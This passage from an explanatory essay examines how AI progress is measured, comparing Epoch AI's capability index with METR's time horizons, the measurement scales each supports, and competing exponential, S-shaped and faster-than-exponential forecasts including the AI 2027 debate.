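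Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped linear function, which rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and is flat on either side. With this function the two steps are equally large. It fitted the data as well as the logistic curve, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864, and predicted scores left out of the fit similarly well. The benchmark results therefore don't show which spacing is right. The choice matters more for the gap between two neighbouring models than for the broad trend, where it may not matter much because both curves rise steadily through the middle of a benchmark's range and the full trend spans many benchmarks.

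Both versions share a stronger assumption, that every benchmark has the same curve apart from being shifted or stretched. If that assumption goes, the straight line can go too. Define a new index, *c*, that doubles with every 5 ECI points:

c = 2^((C − 130)/5).

Convert the benchmark difficulties in the same way and call them δ. Epoch AI's formula then becomes

score = 1 / (1 + (δ_b / c_m)^(k_b)), where k_b = 5α_b / ln 2.

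The new index predicts exactly the same scores as the ECI and still needs only two numbers for each benchmark, so benchmark scores give no reason to prefer one index over the other. On the new index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a score of 1, GPT-5 has 16 and Opus 4.6 has 32. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year, which is sevenfold growth a year on the new index.

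METR's horizon, *h*, already has this form. Its success curve is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where *t* is the time a human takes on the task. This is Epoch AI's formula with log *h* as the capability and log *t* as the difficulty. METR reports *h*, which is the exponential of the capability it has estimated. It also measures difficulty independently of the models' scores, by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI infers difficulty from those scores.

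### What "exponential" requires of a scale

Measurement theory classifies scales by the changes that preserve their structure. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this classification to AI. Its example of an interval scale, which has an arbitrary zero, is a hypothetical capability score from item response theory.

| Scale | Changes that preserve it | Example | Statements it supports |
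|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | A ranking | A is above B |
| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Degrees Celsius | One gain is twice as large as another |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Minutes | A is twice B |

Growth can be called exponential only if it is measured on a ratio scale. The series 1, 2, 4, 8 doubles at every step. Shifting the zero by adding 10 to each value gives 11, 12, 14, 18, which grows by 9%, 17% and 29%. The second series still curves upward, but it has no constant growth factor and so no doubling time. An interval scale is enough if the claim is only that growth is speeding up.

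Gregory Lewis, one of the critics whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in August 2026 that AI capability has no ratio scale and no dependable interval scale either. Lewis separates two links, one between a measurement and the thing it measures, and another between that thing and what people care about. Both links can be imprecise and still preserve order. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. A measurement shows how much better one person is than another only if both links are nearly exact, as in sprinting, where a person who takes twice as long over 100 metres is half as fast. Running speed is just as easy to measure in football, but a player who runs twice as fast isn't necessarily twice as good.

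Lewis finds the same problem with the usual measures of AI. A benchmark percentage has a true zero, but a model that scores zero may still be capable of a great deal. Chess-style ratings can be converted into a ratio scale of winning odds. This works well for games, where being good is almost the same as winning, but most useful work has no opponent. Even if every benchmark in the ECI had the same slope, so that a point always changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, the index would measure success at answering benchmark questions, and how that relates to being good at mathematics or programming would remain unknown.

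This is a strong argument against using any current chart to claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another. The charts still have some use, since Lewis accepts that people can often rank large differences in capability as well as levels of capability. For example, few would doubt that the gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 is larger than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

### Where the exponential in time horizons comes from

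The objection may apply even to time horizons, although minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour. Lewis compared METR's horizons with the plain percentage of tasks each model solved and found that the logarithm of the horizon was roughly linear in that percentage. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 6 more percentage points. Plotted against time, the percentage therefore looks much like the horizon on a logarithmic axis.

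The mix of tasks explains the figure. METR's tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, almost 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling would contain about 6% of them, and a model whose horizon doubled would solve about another 6% of the tasks. The relation between horizon and the share of tasks solved bends slightly near 25%, where the very short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

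This alone doesn't show that the horizon exaggerates progress. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks, the percentages could change a great deal, but the task length at which a model succeeds half the time should stay roughly the same. The straight line in the raw score therefore depends more on the choice of tasks than the trend in the horizon does.

Lewis's further explanation concerns people. In studies of how long people take over test questions, the times usually follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and a difference in ability multiplies the time instead of adding to it. In symbols, with *T* for the time a person needs,

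log T = difficulty − ability.

If that holds for METR's tasks, each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time a human needs by the same factor. A model that passes the same number of difficulty steps each year will then have an exponentially growing horizon. The exponential would come from how human effort grows with difficulty, and we would learn little from it about AI in particular. METR's experience fits this pattern. Its own engineers did tasks from maintaining its software about ten times as fast as contractors did, though few people would call the engineers ten times as capable.

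Lewis then asks what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. In the data Lewis used, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 719, a gain of 426 minutes. An upgrade that took ten weeks would therefore be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Changing the unit or adding a constant wouldn't change this conclusion, because neither alters the relative size of the gaps.

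Noise in the Opus 4.6 estimate doesn't explain the result, since the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger on the horizon than everything before it. On any exponential curve, each doubling adds as much as the quantity had accumulated since the beginning. That is reasonable for something like the number of chips in the world, where a doubling does add as many chips as existed before. The conclusion about Opus 4.6 sounds wrong because people have some independent sense of how much better one model is than another, and by that sense the upgrade was modest. The ECI is consistent with this impression, putting the upgrade at 5 points and the whole stretch from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 at about 24. A defender of the horizon could reply that people's sense of improvement is itself roughly logarithmic, like their hearing of loudness. Lewis allows for that possibility, but anyone who makes this argument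 can no longer defend the horizon as intuitive.

### Equal factors that are not equal gains

Even if we set aside Lewis's objection and accept human time as a measure of difficulty, a tenfold increase in time could add more difficulty in one part of the range than in another. Nguyen and Fithian tested for this in their reanalysis of METR's data.

In Nguyen and Fithian's main analysis, each model has an ability, α, and each task has a difficulty, θ. The logarithm of the odds that the model succeeds is α − βθ, where the slope β is the same for all models. The difficulty of a task is *f*(log *T*), where *T* is its human time, plus random terms for the task and for the family of similar tasks it belongs to. METR's method amounts to assuming that *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never decrease.

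Nguyen and Fithian's curve is close to a straight line except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On all twelve measures of accuracy, it was better than a straight line at predicting results that were not used in the fit. Because of the flat stretch, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller gain than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's plot shows them as equal steps because both are tenfold increases. They compared a model with a 4-minute horizon to one with a 15-minute horizon and found similar success rates at every task length.

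When the researchers plotted the abilities, choosing a zero and a unit to match METR's axis, they reproduced METR's smooth exponential almost exactly (R² = 0.996), despite the flat stretch. Their own time horizons matched METR's plot less well.

The equations show how this can happen. In both methods, a model has an even chance of completing a task of difficulty α/β. METR relates difficulty to the logarithm of time by a straight line, so its log horizon is α/β with a different zero and unit. Nguyen and Fithian use a curve, *f*, so their log horizon is *f*⁻¹(α/β). Where *f* is nearly flat, its inverse is steep, and a small gain in ability produces a large jump in the horizon. But each ability estimate uses a model's results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is only a small part of it. The two methods therefore estimate nearly the same abilities and differ mainly in how they convert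 them into minutes.

METR's plot may thus be a better record of ability than of time. The points are in the right places relative to one another, but the minutes beside them are inaccurate in the middle of the range. This supports the trend but weakens the case for calling it exponential, because ability rises linearly and the growth becomes exponential only when ability is converted into minutes. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the match was not guaranteed, and a more crooked curve would have broken it. Nobody knows the curve's shape beyond 30 hours, where the current tasks end, so a future doubling could be unusually easy or hard.

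### The case for hours as the unit

The best defence of the horizon is that employers pay for labour by the hour. METR describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate. Ten hours of such labour cost ten times as much as one, so the measure is useful to an employer even without a theory of intelligence.

On this reading, the comparison of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 no longer looks absurd. At $100 an hour, a 293-minute task costs about $490 and a 719-minute task about $1,200. The price of the longest task a model can do with a 50% chance of success therefore rose by about $710, which is no stranger than a house more than doubling in price. But this is the price of a single task, and it does not yet show how much work the model can take over in total.

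That total depends on how work divides into short and long tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that working hours were spread evenly across the doublings from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. This range contains about 17 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon would make roughly another 6% of all labour feasible. Even if every hour were worth the same, the price of the longest feasible task would grow exponentially while the amount of feasible work grew linearly. If long tasks made up most of the work, later doublings would add more than earlier ones.

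METR warns in its January note on limitations that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some work is also worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

There is also some evidence against the link between price and difficulty. OpenAI's benchmark SWE-Lancer consists of software jobs with known prices, which should reflect the hours an engineer would need. METR reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. It is unclear whether price was a poor guide to hours in that set or hours were a poor guide to difficulty for models, but either would weaken the argument from wages.

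Hours are therefore a sound unit for the size of a single job, and the reductio applies only to someone who goes on to say that the model's capability, or its total economic value, has doubled. Lewis considers money the least bad measure overall because people care directly about earnings and unemployment, but both also depend on many things besides the models.

### A test with a true zero

Another response is to build a ratio scale from scratch. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposes a test in which models continue a sequence after working out its rule. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean. The difficulty, in bits, is the smallest value over all suitable rules of

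cost of stating the rule + log₂(steps needed to apply it).

A reference language model is used to score how hard the rule is to state. The score is low if the model assigns a high probability to the rule's wording after seeing the sequence, and zero if the model continues the sequence correctly without a hint. Examiners can work out the difficulty before anyone has solved the problem, so the scale doesn't depend on which models exist.

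In a first trial with twelve models, success fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. The models' abilities on the test correlated with the ECI at 0.76. These results are encouraging, but the number of bits depends on the choice of reference model, and continuing sequences is a small part of what people want from AI.

Even on scales with a true zero, progress can look linear or exponential depending on what the scale counts. Hernández-Orallo measures ability in bits, and each additional bit doubles the effort of searching blindly for the rule. A model that goes from 20 bits to 40 has doubled its score, but the search needed has grown about a millionfold. Counting search steps would also give a ratio scale, and steady growth in bits would appear on it as exponential growth.

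### Which statements survive a change of scale

Some statements about progress depend only on the order of the models, so they remain true however one stretches or compresses the axis, as long as the order stays the same.

| Statement | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Model A is ahead of model B | Yes |
| A model first passed this level in March | Yes |
| One developer is four months behind another | Yes, if it means the time between reaching the same level |
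| The latest gain was larger than the one before | No, it needs an interval scale |
| Progress is gradually speeding up | No, it needs an interval scale |
| Model A is twice as capable as model B | No, it needs a ratio scale |
| Capability is growing exponentially | No, it needs a ratio scale |

Claims about progress are safe when they keep to the units that were measured. METR can say that horizons doubled in seven months, because that is a claim about minutes on its tasks. It is harder to justify saying that capability doubled, because minutes on those tasks are not a unit of capability.

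The time by which one model lags another is the same on either scale, because it depends only on dates. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 with an ECI of 157.3. In Epoch AI's data, the first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. It is just as far behind on the index that doubles every 5 ECI points. The percentage gap between two scores does depend on the scale. Compared with the best model of July, Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 162.5, Kimi K3's score is 3% lower on the ECI and 51% lower on the doubling index.

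Measurement error remains, however. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The first model to reach the lower end came out in December 2025 and the first to reach the upper end came out in April 2026, so the lag could plausibly be anywhere from three to seven months.

An abrupt change of pace also remains visible after any smooth change of scale, because rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same number. A jump from 6 to 14 ECI points a year would still be a 2.3-fold jump on the doubling index at the moment it happened. The jump would not carry over if the scale itself changed abruptly at that point, for example because the benchmarks changed in kind when the models did. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024.

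Switching measures is riskier than rescaling one, because it can change the order of the models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 tie on the ECI at 150.0, but METR gives them horizons of 3 hours 34 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, respectively. Rescaling can't turn a tie into a lead, so the two measures must reflect partly different abilities or different errors. A lag in months on one measure may not hold on the other.

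## Testing whether the curve is exponential, S-shaped or faster

Even if we measure AI progress by METR's horizon in minutes, the growth could be exponential, S-shaped or faster than exponential. In March 2025, METR compared three curves for models released since 2019. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Smaller departures from an exponential, whether faster or slower, are much harder to rule out.

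### How late a ceiling becomes visible

Let E be the exponential that a logistic curve follows at first, and K its ceiling. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

y = E × (1 − y/K).

The curve is therefore below its exponential by the same percentage as it has reached of its ceiling. At 10% of the ceiling, for example, it is 10% below the exponential. In the table, *d* is the doubling time at the start.

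| Share of ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Shortfall in doublings | Doubling time at that point | Time since 10% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 1.1 d | 0 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 1.3 d | 1.6 d |
| 50% | 1 | 2 d | 3.2 d |
| 75% | 2 | 4 d | 4.8 d |
| 90% | 3.3 | 10 d | 6.3 d |

The choice of tasks alone can make a measured horizon wrong by a factor of two. A logistic curve falls that far below the exponential it first resembled only at its midpoint, when it has one doubling left before the ceiling.

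A series of models is more informative than a single one because independent errors partly cancel. Errors that mainly affect the newest models don't cancel, and they can look just like a bend in the curve. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the regularization correction at up to 20% for recent models. A logistic curve is also 20% below the exponential that matches its early growth when it reaches a fifth of its ceiling.

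Measuring the doubling time would not reveal an S-shaped curve any earlier. When such a curve reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time has lengthened by 11%. That is within the uncertainty of METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, which has a 95% interval from 18% below the estimate to 23% above.

If a 12-hour horizon followed an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 120 hours and an initial doubling time of 4 months, it would take almost 13 months to reach 60 hours. By then, an exponential without a ceiling would have reached 120 hours. Almost the whole bend in the S-shaped curve would lie above 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement with the version 1.1 tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described those tasks as nearly saturated.

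### A forecast that growth had already turned

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve explains METR's data at least as well as an exponential. They used METR's results for 15 models that were each the best at release, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

Ge and colleagues first fitted a single logistic curve to the horizons. Their fit put the inflection point, where growth per month peaks, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that such a fit put it far in the future. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The date falls between the releases of o3 and GPT-5, which had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes on METR's first suite, so the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 3 to 5 hours.

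The result depends heavily on how one measures errors. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for an early model as for a late one. Ge and colleagues fitted this curve to the horizons themselves. On their measure, giving GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds would add less than 2 to the mean squared error, although that is an error of seven doublings. Missing GPT-5's horizon by 20% would add about 50. The last few models therefore determine the shape, and from late 2024 their horizons rose roughly in a straight line on ordinary axes, which looks like the middle of an S-curve.

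A second model offers a reason why growth could look exponential for years and then stop. It splits a model's horizon, *h*, into two parts:

h = γ₁ × B × (1 + γ₂ × R).

*B* is base capability, which comes from larger models, more data and ordinary training. *R* is the quality of step-by-step reasoning, and it counts only for models trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. In the preferred version, which Ge and colleagues call the sigmoid-link model, *B* and *R* each follow their own logistic curve over time. Base capability was already flattening when reasoning arrived, and reasoning kept the total growing. In the fit, base capability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and reasoning reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. After that, progress levels off unless someone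 finds another breakthrough of the same size.

Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials and splines for the two parts. The table shows each curve's mean squared error on the 15 models, and the square root of that figure, which is a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 min |
| Two parts, both logistic | 204 | 14 min |
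| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 min |
| Two parts, both splines | 512 | 23 min |
| Two parts, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 min |

These figures are weaker evidence than the ranking suggests. They are in-sample errors, meaning that the researchers judged each curve on the same models they had fitted it to. The single logistic curve also had an advantage because its fit minimised exactly this error, whereas METR's fit minimised errors in the logarithm and the two-part fits maximised the likelihood of the individual passes and failures. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line.

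They also proved a theorem about the product of several technologies that each follow a logistic curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point and levels off after the last. In between, its growth rate falls a little each time another technology matures, so its curve can only bend downward on a logarithmic axis. METR's series bends upward after 2023, which the two-part model can reproduce because the 1 in its brackets lets reasoning contribute almost nothing at first and a great deal soon afterwards. The theorem supports the eventual plateau but doesn't explain the recent speed-up.

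### What later models did to the forecast

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day the preprint appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time." Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, has a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured it with version 1.1 of its task suite, on which GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer than on the first version. Raising the preprint's implied ceiling by 55% gives at most 8 hours, which is well below the 12-hour estimate but not below the lower end of its wide confidence interval.

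The single logistic curve was already doubtful before that. In December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the preprint's 15 models. By June 2026, METR judged Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, so a ceiling of a few hours is no longer plausible.

The February releases hardly tested the two-part model, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months on the new TH2 tasks, with no sign of a plateau. A fit that includes earlier models would partly hide a slowdown that began in July, so this result is weaker evidence against the two-part forecast than Opus 4.6 is against the single curve.

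Ge and colleagues also had the narrower aim of showing how fragile such forecasts are. They called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either view. A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but it still presents fragility as the main point and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts. The failure of the June 2025 inflection point is a good example of that fragility.

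*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports the narrower point with a better method. It estimates the difficulty of METR's tasks and the ability of the models together, and lets ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or an S-curve. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponential in the horizon. All four curves predicted left-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The quadratic reached month-long tasks ten months before the straight line, and the S-curve almost never reached them. A METR researcher suggested that including models going back to 2019 would distinguish the curves, but they still differed little in fit after those models were added.

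### Knowing that growth must end

Nobody in this dispute believes that the horizon can double forever on a fixed supply of chips, power and ideas. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that exponentials eventually become S-curves but replies that this doesn't tell anyone when they will bend. Forecasters often expect the bend at about the time they are writing. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that the fall in birth rates would soon slow, and official energy forecasts have repeatedly shown solar installation levelling off the following year. Alexander puts the Pennsylvania preprint first in this list of mistakes.

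The best way to predict the bend is to understand the process. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can estimate where the cases will level off. Aircraft speed records passed through several generations of engine, and Alexander thinks a good engineer could have worked out that the last of them, the ramjet, would stop at about 3,500 km/h. For someone who knows nothing about the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is *A* years old, one common version of the rule gives

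probability that it lasts at least *s* more years = A / (A + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. Its median remaining life is then seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

Under Lindy's Law, the chance that a trend will change depends on its age, which Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape. If that was when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the trend was only two and a quarter years old in December 2026, and the chance of another change within two years rises to 47%. The rule doesn't indicate whether that change would be a speed-up or a slowdown. Lindy's Law is a reasonable reply to someone who expects a plateau merely because plateaus exist, but it gives little assurance that the present pace will last.

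### Whether growth sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and two that Epoch AI built using item response theory, one from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML. In the table, *y* is the measure, *t* is time and the other letters are constants. The last column shows what each curve means for the horizon when *y* is the horizon's logarithm.

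| Curve | Formula | Meaning for the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Exponential growth at two rates |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined lines | Exponential growth with at most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Doubling time shortens slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Doubling time keeps shortening |
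| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Doubling time keeps shortening |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Exponential growth of the logarithm |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the models released before a cutoff date and measuring how far it missed later models, with the next six months as the main test. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Under this method, called expanding-window validation, a curve that fits past data closely only because it has more parameters scores poorly. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and the broad conclusions held in all four.

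On every measure except WeirdML, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several continuously accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test can't distinguish growth that sped up once from growth that is still speeding up. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its results best.

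This is much better evidence than in-sample errors, but the test has two gaps. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so Epoch AI did not test the kind of curve that Ge and colleagues proposed. And although the reasoning split predicts later models well, nobody could have drawn it before reasoning models existed, and no fit to earlier data would have predicted the break.

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and does not allow outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML did not speed up. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate change reliably. The measures on which progress accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. Progress may not have sped up as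 much on work that is harder to check.

The same bend could mean that growth has only temporarily moved to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 LessWrong post, put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under METR's old estimate, and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update still showed the faster pace.

### Whether the tests produced the bend

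Lewis suspects that the 2024 bend comes partly from the tests. A one-unit gain in ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on a test with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 88% on a test with a slope of 2. An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 would read the second result as a gain of two units. If newer tests separate models more sharply and the analysis does not fully account for this, steady progress will seem to speed up when they replace older ones.

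This could happen in METR's suite between the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST ones, because METR fits one slope to each model's results on both. HCAST tasks typically require many steps in a row, which magnifies small differences between models. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time. Lewis found that the trend in the share of tasks solved bends at about 25%, close to where the best models have solved the SWAA tasks and start solving HCAST ones. Different slopes for the two sets of tasks would also explain why counting all the short tasks as solved lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6.

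The ECI estimates a slope for every benchmark, which avoids the simple version of the problem. But Lewis argues that many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are especially good, so adding them tilts the index towards those models' strengths. Lewis estimates that the newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. The WeirdML index, which relies on one low-slope benchmark throughout, shows no bend.

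The lack of a bend in WeirdML fits both explanations, though. Epoch AI would expect it because developers trained their models for other things, and Lewis would expect it because the test stayed the same. Lewis calls the evidence for the artefact far from conclusive. Still, the possible artefact makes the agreement between METR and the ECI weaker evidence, since both could have acquired the same distortion when reasoning tests became common. A better check would be to run models from before and after 2024 on one set of tasks with similar slopes across the whole range of difficulty.

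### A doubling time that keeps shrinking

A single change of pace turns one exponential into another. The more radical hypothesis is that every doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *d₁* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

d₁ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months.

When *r* is below 1, this total never exceeds d₁/(1 − r), however many doublings it includes. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. The table compares this with an exponential with a constant 3.6-month doubling time.

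| Months from start | Growth factor, constant doubling time | Growth factor, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 |
| 18 | 32 | 96 |
| 24 | 102 | about 1,400 |
| 30 | about 320 | about 130,000 |
| 36 | 1,024 | infinite |

The two curves differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measured horizon, and by a factor of more than 13 after two years.

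The hypothesis that AI progress is faster than exponential became widely known through AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, one of its supporting documents, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated the probability that the hypothesis is true. Lifland gave it 45% and Jurkovic 40%, and both put most of the rest on an ordinary exponential. Their empirical reason was METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019, although few models supported the shorter estimate. Their conceptual reason was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a long project already has most of the skills for a longer one. They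 were unsure whether this applied to AI.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, published a long critique of the forecast. One objection was that many different curves are "superexponential", and the forecast used a strange one, in which the date the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly doubling times shorten. A model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would therefore reach infinity on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer first doubling time. They argued that the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the models already are, so the whole curve should shift to a later date. This answers the objection well, but it makes the forecast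 depend on knowing how doubling times vary with the horizon.

Past data gives little help with that. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. They were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other a horizon of a few months. The authors agreed that many different futures fit the data. A rough calculation with newer models gives the same result. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times in 35 months. A constant doubling time of 4.7 months would produce this, and so would a first doubling of 6.4 months with each later one 10% shorter. Halfway through the period, the two curves differ by a factor of about 1.7. The second reaches infinity 29 months after Opus 4.6. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried fitting a curve that reaches infinity at some date, but the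 data hardly moved that date from the initial guess.

titotal also ran the AI 2027 model backwards and found that the faster-than-exponential version matched past horizons poorly. The AI Futures Project traced much of the mismatch to a programming mistake, which had also brought the forecast forward by about nine months. The corrected version matched the past much better. The authors admit that this was partly luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing. They also agree with titotal that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and could be a blip or a new, faster exponential.

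The AI Futures Project's case for faster-than-exponential growth now rests on two conceptual arguments. One is that an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because its success rate would not fall below the threshold at any length. An ordinary exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than that. titotal replied that an infinite horizon makes little sense, because it would mean succeeding at tasks that take a person an infinite amount of time. The AI Futures Project answers that the horizon is relative to people, so the AI needs only to succeed often enough at whatever people can do, however long that takes them. Its success rate could fall with task length and still level off above 80%. The project concedes that the rate might instead drop below 80% at extreme lengths, which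 would leave the horizon huge but finite.

The other argument extends the point about long projects by claiming that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. These skills apply to almost every long task, so improving them should help with many at once. titotal doubts this for language models because they learn from examples. Tutorials for a week's work are plentiful, but a year-long job usually needs someone with years of experience.

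The argument from infinite horizons, even if correct, shows that the curve must bend eventually, but not when. Alexander found the same weakness in the argument for a plateau. In its January note on limitations, METR calls the argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth good but warns that there is little data on how strong the effect will be. The LessWrong post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that METR's own measure doesn't yet give the idea much support.

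In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), each doubling of the time horizon needs 8% less additional progress than the one before by default. The model measures that progress by the effective computing power used in training, which includes gains from better algorithms, instead of by time. It treats this shrinking requirement separately from the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. According to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, changing the 8% to zero moves the model's date for superintelligence from 2034 to after 2045.

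The 8% comes largely from judgement. Lifland compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, and this comparison implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30%. Lifland expects the effect to become substantial only when horizons reach weeks or months, but METR's version 1.1 tasks stop at 30 hours.

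## Finding what drives the growth and whether it can last

Time horizons grew because AI companies trained models with more computing power, found better training methods and hired more researchers, and lately because AI systems took over part of the research. The trend will last only as long as these causes do, and some of the inputs could run short within a few years. Knowing which of them matters most is therefore more useful for forecasting 2028 than fitting another curve to the same data.

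### How growing inputs look on different scales

Researchers call the amount of calculation that goes into training a model its training compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that error falls as a power of compute:

L = (C₀/C)^0.05

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text, *C* is training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling compute lowers the loss by about 3.4% from any starting point. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute.

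These small gains added up because companies multiplied their compute year after year. The table assumes that compute quadruples every year and the time horizon grows in proportion to it. This roughly matches 2019 to 2025, when both grew three- to fourfold a year.

| Year | Training compute | Loss | Doublings of compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 1 min |
| 1 | 4 | 93% | 2 | 4 min |
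| 2 | 16 | 87% | 4 | 16 min |
| 3 | 64 | 81% | 6 | 1 h 4 min |
| 4 | 256 | 76% | 8 | 4 h 16 min |

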